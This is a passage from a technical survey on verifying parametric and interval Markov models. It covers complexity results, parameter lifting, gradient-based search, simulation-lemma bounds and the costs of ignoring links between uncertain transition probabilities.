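Parameter synthesis for Markov chains takes polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed, and so does checking a fixed policy of a parametric MDP. Deciding whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 is also easy, as long as no parameter value reduces a transition's probability to 0. For harder problems, some algorithms divide the parameter values into small regions and prove the property for each one. Others search for a single value that satisfies or violates the property, without proving anything about the rest.

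### A fixed number of parameters

The only unknowns in the solution function $f/g$ are the parameters, however many states the chain has. Deciding whether polynomial inequalities have a real solution takes polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.

The argument also requires $f$ and $g$ to be short. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) show in *Parametric Markov Chains* that the degree of each is at most the number of states if every transition probability is linear in the parameters. A polynomial of degree 100 can have up to 101 terms in one variable, 5,151 in two, 176,851 in three and about $4.7 \times 10^{13}$ in ten. For a fixed number of parameters, the bound on the number of terms is polynomial in the number of states, with an exponent equal to the number of parameters.

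Setting a parameter to 0 or 1 can remove transitions, so the algorithm treats these values separately. Each of the $k$ parameters is 0, 1 or in between, which gives at most $3^k$ cases. Within each case, the set of possible transitions stays the same.

Junges and colleagues prove that the problem for parametric MDPs is in NP when the number of parameters is fixed. If the designer chooses both the parameters and the policy, the policy is a short proof, because fixing it leaves a chain that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The parameter values can't serve as the proof because they may be irrational. If the parameters have to work for every policy, the proof is a policy that is worst at suitable parameter values. The algorithm then looks for parameter values, the only unknowns, at which no other action does worse than this policy's and the policy still meets the threshold. Junges and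 colleagues leave open whether the problem is harder than P, even with a single parameter.

Hutschenreiter and colleagues prove that, even for Markov chains with one parameter, it is NP-complete to decide whether some parameter value satisfies a given PCTL formula. The problem is in P if the formula only combines thresholds on reachability probabilities or expected rewards with "and", "or" and "not".

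### Few uncertain transitions and approximate answers

*Reachability in Augmented Interval Markov Chains* (Chonev, 2017) extends interval chains with constraints that certain transitions have equal probabilities. For example, a robot may slip with the same unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.3, in two corridors.

Parameter synthesis for these chains is in P if the number of uncertain transitions is constant. The algorithm keeps only the start, the target and the states with uncertain transitions. All probabilities out of the other states are known, so linear equations give the probability that each kept state is the next one the chain visits. With $N$ uncertain transitions, at most $N+2$ states remain and the polynomial system has at most $2N+2$ unknowns, regardless of the original chain's size. The result of Hutschenreiter and colleagues covers more chains, because it allows one parameter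 to appear on any number of transitions.

Chonev also shows that an approximate version is in NP if every possible transition has probability at least some known $\varepsilon > 0$ in all models. The algorithm must answer correctly if the best achievable probability differs from the threshold by more than $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, it may give either answer.

The short proof of a yes-answer is a list of rounded parameter values. In a chain with $n$ states, changing every transition probability by at most

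$$d = \varepsilon\left(1 - (1+\delta)^{-1/(2n)}\right)$$

without adding or removing transitions changes the reachability probability by at most $\delta$. With 100 states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the step $d$ is about 0.000005. A coin whose heads probability lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$ then has about 40,000 rounded values, and 16 bits are enough to write one down. Finding the right values is another matter, since ten such coins have about $10^{46}$ combinations.

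This rounding does not work when the answer must be exact. For any positive integer $r$, Chonev builds a chain without cycles whose highest success probability is $\sqrt{r}$, scaled and shifted by known constants. Combining several such chains encodes the square-root-sum problem, so the exact problem is at least as hard. The later proof of ETR-completeness implies this lower bound.

### Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1

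As in interval chains, whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so all graph-preserving values give the same answer. An algorithm can set every parameter to 1/2 and analyse the resulting graph in polynomial time.

If parameters may also be 0 or 1, the problem is in NP, because a list of which parameters are 0, which are 1 and which lie in between is a short proof. Junges and colleagues classify the possible questions for simple chains, and the same classification holds for simple MDPs.

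| Do some parameter values make the reachability probability... | Graph-preserving values | All values from 0 to 1 | Only the values 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0? | P | P | NP-complete |
| below 1? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| exactly 0? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| exactly 1? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With a fixed number of parameters, all of these problems are in P. Deciding whether the probability of reaching the target can be above 0 stays easy when parameters can take any value from 0 to 1, because setting a parameter to 0 or 1 only removes transitions, which never creates a new path to the target. The problem becomes hard if every parameter must be exactly 0 or 1. For example, $x(1-x)$ is positive at $x=1/2$ but 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$.

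The hardness proof for "below 1" encodes a Boolean formula in a chain that visits the formula's clauses in turn. At each clause, extra parameters select a literal, and the chain flips the coin for that literal's variable. The chain moves to the target if the literal comes out false and otherwise continues to the next clause, returning to the first clause after the last.

Coins that represent a satisfying assignment keep the chain in this loop forever, so it reaches the target with probability 0. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every round has some chance of a false literal whatever the coins are, so the chain eventually reaches the target with probability 1. The construction therefore also proves hardness for "exactly 0".

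These questions are much easier without shared parameters. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* shows that all of them are in P for interval chains, even with open intervals. An algorithm for interval chains can decide separately in each state which transitions have probability zero, but with shared parameters a coin must have the same bias in every clause where its variable occurs.

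### Computing the solution function

*State elimination* computes the solution function by removing one state at a time. Before removing a state $s$, it connects every predecessor $u$ of $s$ directly to every successor $t$:

$$P(u,t) \;\leftarrow\; P(u,t) + P(u,s)\,\frac{1}{1-P(s,s)}\,P(s,t).$$

The fraction accounts for runs that return to $s$ several times before leaving.

In the earlier two-coin game, the second coin either restarts the game or loses it. Removing that coin gives the first one a loop with probability $(1-x)y$. Dividing the probability $x$ of an immediate win by $1-(1-x)y$ gives the solution function $x/(1-(1-x)y)$.

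This procedure is essentially Gaussian elimination on a system of linear equations whose coefficients are fractions of polynomials. Without simplification, the fractions can become exponentially large. The tool PARAM and the model checker PRISM therefore cancel common factors at every step, but finding these factors takes a lot of computation for polynomials in several variables. The model checker Storm reduces this computation by caching results and storing polynomials in partly factorised form.

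*Fraction-free* elimination avoids the search for common factors. Each step multiplies rows by polynomials so that no fractions arise, then divides by a polynomial that it knows to be a factor:

$$a_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{a_{mm}\,a_{ij} - a_{im}\,a_{mj}}{a_{m-1,m-1}}.$$

Here $m$ is the step number, and the divisor is the diagonal entry used in the previous step. The division never leaves a remainder, and it limits how fast the degree of the polynomials grows. If the entries start out linear, their degree is at most 21 after 20 steps, whereas without the division it could double at every step and exceed a million.

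Even the final result can be exponentially long. Suppose a procedure succeeds if $k$ coins all land tails, where coin $i$ lands heads with probability $x_i$. The chain has $k+2$ states, and its solution function is $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_k)$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^k$ terms, which is more than a billion for 30 coins. In this case, keeping the brackets avoids the problem.

In 2017, Hutschenreiter and colleagues added fraction-free elimination to Storm and compared it with Storm's two existing methods. One test used chains in which every transition had its own parameter. With five states and 30 parameters, the existing methods took more than 40 seconds and the new one took about two. With six states and 42 parameters, only the new method finished within 30 minutes, and with seven states none did. On a model of an anonymity protocol with two parameters, the existing methods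 solved about 25,000 equations in under three minutes, while the new method timed out. The number of parameters can affect running time far more than the number of states.

Once $f$ and $g$ are known, a solver for polynomial constraints can search a region for parameter values that violate the threshold. If it proves that none exist, the property holds throughout the region. The tool PROPhESY follows this approach.

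### Parameter lifting

*Parameter lifting* avoids computing the solution function. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster than Ever* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for parametric chains and MDPs. The method gives every state its own copy of each parameter, which removes the dependencies between states and leaves an interval problem that standard algorithms can solve. If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the region of parameter values and tries again on the smaller regions.

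Take the coin that must land heads and then tails, with a heads probability $x$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$. We want to prove that $x(1-x) \ge 0.2$. The first pass treats the two flips as independent, so nature picks 0.4 for both steps and the lower bound is only 0.16. The true value might be higher, so the method splits the interval at 0.5:

- On $[0.4, 0.5]$, heads has probability at least 0.4 and tails at least 0.5, so the bound is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$.
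- On $[0.5, 0.6]$, heads has probability at least 0.5 and tails at least 0.4, so the bound is again 0.20.

Every coin in the range belongs to one of the two halves, so this proves the property. Splitting works because the two copies of $x$ can differ by at most the width of a region. With $N$ equal regions, the proven bound is $0.24 - 0.08/N$.

| Number of equal pieces | Width of each piece | Proven lower bound |
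|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.0025 | 0.239 |

An algorithm saves work by splitting only the pieces still inconclusive. For the threshold 0.239, 18 pieces of suitable unequal widths are enough. But if the threshold is exactly 0.24, the method never finishes, because the piece that starts at 0.4 always has a lower bound slightly below 0.24. False properties are often easy to refute by testing single values. For example, testing $x = 0.4$ refutes the claim that the probability is always at least 0.245.

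The original method requires graph-preserving regions in which every parameter has its own closed interval. Each transition probability must also be monotone in each parameter, so that its extreme values lie at interval endpoints. Nature then chooses only among endpoints, and the interval problem for a parametric chain becomes an ordinary MDP with one action per combination of endpoints. For a parametric MDP, the problem becomes a two-player stochastic game because the agent also chooses actions.

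Quatmann and colleagues applied lifting to models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. The main obstacle is the number of regions. Halving the range of each of $k$ parameters produces $2^k$ regions, or about a million for 20 parameters. Jansen and colleagues recommend lifting for at most about 15 parameters, or for models in which the links between states have little effect.

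Lifting can also map out where a property holds. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, divide the parameter space into rectangles where the property always holds, rectangles where it always fails and a small undecided remainder. In their variant of the Knuth–Yao die, two coins with heads probabilities $p$ and $q$ produce the outcome "two" with probability

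$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

The probability equals the threshold 3/20 along a curve, so finitely many rectangles cannot cover the whole parameter space. The example map covers 95% of it. Away from the curve, large rectangles suffice. For instance, the probability is at most 1/9 for all $p$ between 1/10 and 9/10 and all $q$ between 3/4 and 5/6. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) presents maps of this kind for continuous-time models, including a polling system and a flexible manufacturing system.

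### Merging flips of the same coin

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by changing the chain before lifting it. Its *big-step transformation* merges successive transitions that use the same parameter. In the coin example, it replaces the two flips with one transition of probability $x(1-x)$, which lies between 0.24 and 0.25 on the whole interval. Parameter lifting then proves the property without any split.

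Merging also helps if the flips are on different branches. Suppose a chain picks one of two branches with probability 1/2 each. One branch succeeds if a coin with heads probability $x$ lands heads, and the other succeeds if the same coin lands tails. The success probability is $\frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}(1-x) = \frac{1}{2}$ for every $x$, but lifting on $[0,1]$ gives only the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the path probabilities before replacing $x$ by an interval gives exactly 1/2.

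The probabilities of the merged transitions need not be monotonic in $x$, so the original form of lifting cannot handle them. Heck and colleagues therefore use interval chains instead of MDPs. Their version also accepts regions that include 0 and 1, as well as integer-valued parameters.

They implemented both ideas in Storm and ran them on a single processor core with a one-hour limit. To obtain difficult thresholds, they searched for the best parameter values by gradient descent, then used Storm to try to prove that no value in the region improves on the result by more than a small margin, down to $10^{-5}$.

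| Task | Without the new technique | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark "nrp", big-step transformation | times out with 5 parameters | 2 seconds with 100 parameters |
| One state with 23 successors, interval chains instead of MDPs | 126 seconds | under 1 second |
| One state with 24 to 32 successors, interval chains instead of MDPs | runs out of 32 GB of memory | under 1 second |
| 65,536 versions of a power controller with two continuous parameters, checked jointly instead of one by one | 699 seconds | 0.62 seconds |

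In this test, the MDP in the original method needs $2^{n-1}$ actions for a state with $n$ successors, which explains the memory problem. On models that both versions can handle, interval chains take 1.46 times as long on average. The big-step transformation never increased the number of regions, but on some models it took more time than it saved.

### Monotonicity

If the success probability never falls as a parameter grows, its minimum lies at the parameter's lowest value and its maximum at the highest. In the game with two coins, the probability of winning rises with both $x$ and $y$. For $x$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $y$ in $[0.3, 0.7]$, it is therefore enough to evaluate the worst case, $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.3$, to show that the player wins with probability at least 0.488 throughout the rectangle.

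We can often establish monotonicity without computing the solution function. For graph-preserving values, monotonicity holds if, in every state where the chain flips the coin, heads leads to a state at least as good as the one tails leads to. Both coins in the game meet this condition, because heads on the first wins outright, and heads on the second restarts the game while tails loses it.

The condition fails for the coin that must land heads and then tails, because heads helps on the first flip and hurts on the second. The success probability $x(1-x)$ has derivative $1-2x$, so it rises up to $x = 0.5$ and then falls. After a split at 0.5, the minimum on each half is 0.24, at the outer end. This proves even the bound that lifting alone never reaches. Heck and colleagues note that knowing which parameters are monotone also lets lifting avoid useless splits.

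### Searching for one good value

An engineer who can choose the parameters needs only one set of values that meets the target. An ordinary model checker can confirm a proposed set in polynomial time if the values are fractions with reasonably short numerators and denominators, so the search can use any heuristic.

Convex optimisation starts from a guess and simplifies the equations near it. The difficult terms are products such as $x\,p$, where $x$ is a parameter and $p$ is a state's success probability. Near a guess $(x_0, p_0)$, we can replace the product by the linear expression

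$$x\,p \approx x_0\,p + p_0\,x - x_0\,p_0.$$

The error is $(x-x_0)(p-p_0)$, which is at most 0.0001 if neither $x$ nor $p$ changes by more than 0.01. The algorithm solves the simplified problem, computes the true probabilities at the new parameter values, and repeats.

Gradient descent computes how the success probability changes with each parameter and moves the parameters a small step in the best direction. If the vector $v$ of reachability probabilities satisfies $v = Av + b$, differentiating both sides gives

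$$\partial v = (I-A)^{-1}\big((\partial A)\,v + \partial b\big).$$

An algorithm can therefore find the gradient by solving linear equations. Heck and colleagues report that convex optimisation and gradient descent handle models with thousands of parameters.

Solving the equations requires storing the whole chain. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) instead estimates the gradient from simulated runs. For each successful run, the algorithm adds up the derivatives of the logarithms of the transition probabilities. The estimate is the average of these sums over all runs, with failed runs counted as 0.

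For the coin example, a successful run contributes $1/x - 1/(1-x)$, and such runs have probability $x(1-x)$. The average is $(1-x) - x = 1-2x$, which is the derivative. At $x = 0.4$, each successful run contributes about 0.833, and 24% of runs succeed, so the estimate approaches 0.2. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.004.

Gall and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if runs end with probability 1 and the transition probabilities meet standard smoothness conditions. The method also works for continuous state spaces, which a finite matrix cannot represent. In their experiments, it handled models orders of magnitude larger than those that methods based on solving linear equations could handle.

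However, a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. Suppose that the heads probability of the coin lies in $[0.4, 0.7]$ and we want to know whether $x(1-x) \ge 0.22$ throughout. The property fails at $x = 0.7$, where the probability is 0.21, but gradient descent from $x = 0.45$ misses this violation because it moves left and stops at 0.4, where the probability is 0.24. Starting from 0.55 would find it, but in a model with hundreds of parameters we cannot try every starting point.

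| Method | Can it prove a property for a whole region? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Solution function with a constraint solver | Yes | Size grows quickly with the number of parameters |
| Parameter lifting | Yes, unless the threshold equals the optimum | May need very many regions |
| Monotonicity check | Yes, if the check succeeds for all parameters | Often inconclusive |
| Convex optimisation | No, it finds single values | May miss the best values |
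| Gradient descent with linear equations | No, it finds single values | May stop at a local optimum |
| Gradient descent with simulated runs | No, it finds single values | Local optima and random error |

For a fixed policy, search can therefore quickly refute a guarantee, but proving it requires one of the first three methods. Heck and colleagues write that lifting is currently the only viable way to verify whole regions beyond toy examples.

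## How much weaker does a guarantee become as the model becomes less precise?

For discounted reward, a guarantee weakens gradually, and an exact formula gives the largest possible loss. The probability of eventually reaching a state has no such formula in general, because an arbitrarily small error in the model can change that probability from 0 to 1. Treating linked probabilities as independent weakens the guarantee further, sometimes by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

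### Three sources of loss

The coin that must land heads and then tails shows how the losses add up.

| What we assume about the coin | Guaranteed success probability | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.25 | none |
| It has one unknown heads probability in [0.4, 0.6] | 0.24 | real ignorance: 0.01 |
| Each flip has its own heads probability in [0.4, 0.6] | 0.16 | ignored link: 0.08 |
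| The same, computed with an error of up to 0.001 | 0.159 | numerical error: 0.001 |

More data reduces uncertainty about the transition probabilities, a model with shared parameters preserves the dependencies between them, and more computation reduces the numerical error.

*Abstraction error* is similar to numerical error. A drone's position is continuous, so a finite model has to group positions into regions. The probability of moving from one region to another depends on where in the first region the drone is, so even if we know the physics exactly, the model needs an interval that covers the probabilities for all those positions. Badings builds such models for drone flight and spacecraft docking. Smaller regions give narrower intervals but more states.

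### The largest possible loss for discounted reward

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy is fixed. Let $P$ be the true transition matrix and $\hat P$ our estimate. In each row, the absolute errors sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

$$V - \hat V = \gamma (P - \hat P)\,V + \gamma \hat P\,(V - \hat V).$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The last term is at most $\gamma D$, because each row of $\hat P$ only averages such differences. In the other term, each row of $P - \hat P$ sums to 0, so we can subtract the same constant from every entry of $V$ without changing the result. The values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers of size at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. Therefore

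$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this bound the *simulation lemma*. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it allows the value to move by up to 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the true maximum is smaller. The derivation above lets the model misplace another $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two chains still have in common. Two distributions whose absolute differences sum to $\varepsilon$ overlap in $1-\varepsilon/2$ of their probability, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. Only the rest can earn a different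 reward, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

A chain with one rewarding state reaches this bound exactly. In the estimated model, the chain stays in that state forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step, so the state's value is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In the true model, the chain moves with probability 0.005 per step to an absorbing state with no reward. The absolute errors in the estimated row of transition probabilities sum to 0.01, and the value falls to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.995) \approx 66.9$. This has the same effect on the value as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.985.

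The table shows both bounds for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, as a share of the highest possible value.

| Discount factor | Simulation lemma | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 500% | 83.3% |
| 0.9999 | 5,000% | 98.0% |

A bound above 100% is uninformative, so the older formula becomes useless for discount factors close to 1. For small errors, it is still the best possible linear approximation. Under the exact formula, keeping the loss below 1% of the highest value requires the errors in each row to sum to at most about 0.0002 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.00002 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

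These bounds depend only on the distance between two models, so they hold for linked uncertainty sets as well as rectangular ones. If every model in the set is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, a policy's robust value is at most $D$ below its estimated value. The loss can be twice as large when the estimated model is also used to choose the policy. The estimated model may overstate the value of its own best policy by up to $D$ and understate the value of the truly best policy by up to $D$, so Lobel and Parr bound the difference between the two policies' true values by $2D$.

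### Why reachability has no such bound

Suppose a machine fails at each step with an unknown probability $f$ between 0 and 0.001. If $f = 0$, it never fails. For any other $f$, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is $(1-f)^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the machine eventually fails with probability 1. The worst-case probability of ever failing is therefore 1, and it stays 1 however much we narrow the interval, unless we rule out every positive $f$.

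| Upper bound on $f$ | Worst case within 1,000 steps | Worst case without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

With a deadline, a more precise model gives a better guarantee. Discounting by a factor of $\gamma$ acts as a random deadline, because it has the same effect as ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the expected time to this deadline grows without limit, and the bounds for discounted reward become uninformative.

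Including a single endpoint in an interval can also reduce a high guarantee to 0. Heck and colleagues describe a chain that reaches its goal with probability $p$ for every $p$ below 1, but with probability 0 at $p = 1$. The guarantee is 0.9 if $p$ lies between 0.9 and 0.999999, but it falls to 0 if the interval extends to 1.

### What restores continuity

Such jumps need a transition that is possible in one model and impossible in another. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves a bound for models with the same possible transitions. Suppose that each probability differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between two models with the same $n$ states, and that every possible transition has probability at least $\eta$ in both. The probabilities of reaching a goal then differ by at most

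$$\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right)^{2n} - 1.$$

The printed theorem requires the lower bound $\eta$ in only one of the models, but the proof needs it in both.

The proof uses the fact that the reachability probability is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with non-negative coefficients and degree at most $n$. Every transition probability changes by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon/\eta$ between the two models, so each polynomial changes by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon/\eta)^n$. Their ratio therefore changes by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon/\eta)^{2n}$. The bound also holds for parity objectives and two-player games.

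With ten states, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the probability can change by at most 0.02. With 1,000 states, the formula gives a bound of 6.4, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.01, we would need to know every transition probability to within about 0.0000005.

Any general bound on how much a guarantee changes must depend on the number of states. In Chatterjee's example, a walker starts in the middle of a line and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. On a line with 101 positions, it reaches the left end first with probability 0.5. If each step goes left with probability 0.501 instead, this rises to 0.55, and with 0.51 it rises to 0.88. For small errors, the change is about 50 times the error, and doubling the length of the line doubles the change. The general bound grows in the same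 proportion but is much looser. For an error of 0.001 on the 101-position line, it allows a change of 0.498, ten times the actual change.

A fixed set of possible transitions is sufficient for continuity but not always necessary. Suppose the machine's mission also ends successfully with probability 0.01 at each step. The probability of failing before the end is then $f/(f+0.01)$, which changes smoothly even at $f=0$. For $f$ up to 0.001, this probability is at most about 0.09.

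When a learned interval includes 0, researchers often assume they know which transitions are possible and replace the lower bound with a tiny positive number. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe this practice in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. They note that reachability algorithms can handle the zero directly, but that for more general requirements, nature could otherwise change the graph by setting the probability to 0. The replacement prevents this, but it makes $\eta$ tiny, so Chatterjee's bound still isn't useful.

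Continuity can fail even with a fixed graph if we compare two processes instead of evaluating one. The *probabilistic bisimilarity distance* measures how differently two states behave and is 0 if their behaviour is identical. Two fair coins flipped forever have distance 0. If one lands heads with probability 0.501, any way of pairing their flips produces a mismatch with probability at least 0.001 per round, so a mismatch eventually occurs with probability 1 and the distance is 1. Verification tools merge states that behave identically, so if they use estimated probabilities, they may merge states that actually behave differently.

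*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter notion of identical behaviour, under which small errors can cause only small distances, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding states that satisfy it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proved that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It also characterised when the distance is continuous for states that behave differently, and showed that checking this adds little to the computation needed for the distance itself.

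### Sensitivity analysis for a given model

General bounds must hold for the worst chain of a given size, and most chains are much less sensitive. For the robot at the stiff door, an error of 0.05 in each probability lowers the chance of success from 0.889 to 0.833, a loss of 0.056. Chatterjee's formula gives an upper bound of more than 10 on this loss.

Sensitivity analysis instead computes derivatives for a specific model. If each probability at the door can be off by up to $w$, then in the worst case the robot gets through with probability $0.8-w$ and jams with probability $0.1+w$. The robust value is then $(0.8-w)/0.9$, so each additional 0.01 of possible error lowers the guarantee by about 0.011.

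Derivatives also show which probability we should measure more carefully. Moving 0.01 of probability from "try again" to "jam" lowers the chance of success by about 0.010. Moving 0.01 from "get through" to "try again" lowers it by only about 0.001, because the robot usually succeeds on a later push.

In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute such derivatives for models whose uncertainty sets depend on parameters, as the intervals at the door depend on $w$. Their method differentiates the linear program for the robust value, and it can find the $k$ parameters with the largest derivatives among thousands. They applied it to models with more than a million states.

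A derivative only describes the effect of small changes. The success probability $x(1-x)$ of the coin procedure has derivative 0 at $x = 0.5$, but moving $x$ to 0.4 or 0.6 still lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.24. A derivative therefore helps decide where to reduce uncertainty, but it does not replace a worst-case computation over the whole set.

### How ignored links add up

Suppose we repeat the two-flip procedure $n$ times with the same coin and need every round to succeed. The true worst case is $0.24^n$. If every flip has its own unknown probability, the guarantee is only $0.16^n$, which is smaller by a factor of $1.5^n$.

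| Rounds | All succeed, shared bias | All succeed, independent flips | Ratio | At least one succeeds, shared bias | At least one succeeds, independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.00080 | 0.00010 | 7.6 | 0.746 | 0.582 |
| 10 | $6.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 58 | 0.936 | 0.825 |
| 20 | $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 3,325 | 0.996 | 0.969 |

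Over ten rounds, not knowing the coin's bias lowers the guarantee by a factor of only 1.5, while ignoring the link lowers it by another factor of 58.

The loss does not always grow with more rounds. In the last two columns, where one success is enough, it rises from 0.08 to 0.16 over the first five rounds, then falls to 0.03 after twenty. Ignoring the links weakens the guarantee most when a task needs many uncertain steps to go right, and less when the agent can keep trying.

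The loss also depends on how we write the model. Heck and colleagues give two chains that flip the same two coins in different orders and have the same success probability for every pair of biases. For one range of biases, replacing the parameters by intervals gives success probabilities from 0.22 to 0.66 in one chain and from 0.33 to 0.55 in the other. For a second range of biases, the other order gives the narrower range of success probabilities, so neither order is always better.

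### Links within a single distribution

Intervals can lose information even if the uncertainty in different states and actions is independent. Suppose one wind direction carries a drone into region A or B, and another carries it into C or D. Each wind has probability 0.5, and the drone's exact starting position determines which of the two regions it enters. If only A and B are dangerous, the drone enters a dangerous region with probability exactly 0.5. An interval model gives each region a probability between 0 and 0.5, so it allows A and B to have probability 0.5 each, which raises the probability of danger to 1.

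In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) avoid this loss with two other kinds of model. *Multi-interval MDPs* also account for clusters of successors, such as A and B together. *Set-valued MDPs* give each cluster a fixed probability and let nature choose a state within it. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division into regions, both kinds give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs, and that set-valued MDPs give the tightest. Set-valued MDPs are also faster to solve than multi-interval ones because they need no linear programming.

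A similar loss occurs in *factored* MDPs, where several components change independently and the probability of a joint outcome is a product. Suppose machine 1 keeps working with a probability $p$ in $[0.2, 0.6]$ and machine 2 with a probability $q$ in $[0.1, 0.3]$. The usual interval model multiplies the bounds:

| Outcome | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | $pq$ | [0.02, 0.18] |
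| Only machine 1 works | $p(1-q)$ | [0.14, 0.54] |
| Only machine 2 works | $(1-p)q$ | [0.04, 0.24] |
| Neither works | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | [0.28, 0.72] |

Nature can now choose probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14 for the two outcomes in which machine 1 works. Machine 1 then works with probability 0.16, although we know that this probability is at least 0.2.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, keep more of the link by using *McCormick inequalities*. Since $p-0.2$ and $q-0.1$ are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out gives $pq \ge 0.1p + 0.2q - 0.02$, which is linear if we treat $pq$ as a new variable. Four such inequalities bound each product, and the result is a linear program of moderate size. In the example, the probability that the machines end up in the same condition, both working or both broken, is at least 0.42.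 The McCormick inequalities give this bound, whereas the interval model gives only 0.30, the sum of its two lower bounds.

### Gaps in published examples

The interval model's bounds can be far from the true values when states share parameters. In Heck and colleagues' running example, a chain with parameters $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7, the highest probability of reaching a certain state is 17.5%. The interval model gives 29.4%, which is too high to prove that the probability stays below 20%. In a second example, about commuting by bus or bicycle, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0.2, but the true minimum is 0.4. The big-step transformation narrows both gaps enough to prove these bounds without any split.

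### Are rectangular models too pessimistic?

The main argument for rectangular models is that they are tractable and safe, since a guarantee for the larger rectangular set also holds for the linked set inside it. Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) contrast this with earlier methods for factored MDPs, which approximate the value function and give no formal bound on the policy's performance.

Junges and colleagues object that interval analysis is "often too pessimistic", because it considers behaviour that cannot occur. This can lead to a worse decision as well as a weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent can choose between the two-flip procedure and an alternative that succeeds with probability exactly 0.2. The procedure is the better choice, because it succeeds with probability at least 0.24 for every coin in the range. But its lower bound in the interval model is only 0.16, so an agent relying on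 that bound would choose the alternative.

If a policy passes the check on the rectangular set, the yes-or-no answer is correct despite the pessimism, and there is no reason to solve the harder problem. If it fails and the links are real, the check is inconclusive until we know whether the worst case it found can occur. In the example of Heck and colleagues, the 29.4% requires $p = 0.6$ in one state and $1-p = 0.7$ in another, which no value of $p$ satisfies.

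We can also use known relationships between transition probabilities to shrink the set before making it rectangular. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 paper, a Mars rover communicates through two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. At each position, the probability of successful communication is a known weighted average of the two. Suppose that $0.8\theta_1 + 0.2\theta_2$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 at one position, and $0.2\theta_1 + 0.8\theta_2$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 at another. Averaging these bounds shows that the success probability at a position with equal weights is between 0.6 and 0.7, even if the rover has never been there. If we treated the positions as independent, the probability at that unvisited position could be anything from 0 to 1.

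The reliabilities that fit the known bounds are still linked across positions, which makes the best policy hard to find. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore propose a series of larger rectangular sets that contain all of these reliabilities. Tighter sets give better guarantees but take longer to solve, and the guarantee from any of them also holds for the original set.

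## How much data does a guarantee need when the probabilities are estimated?

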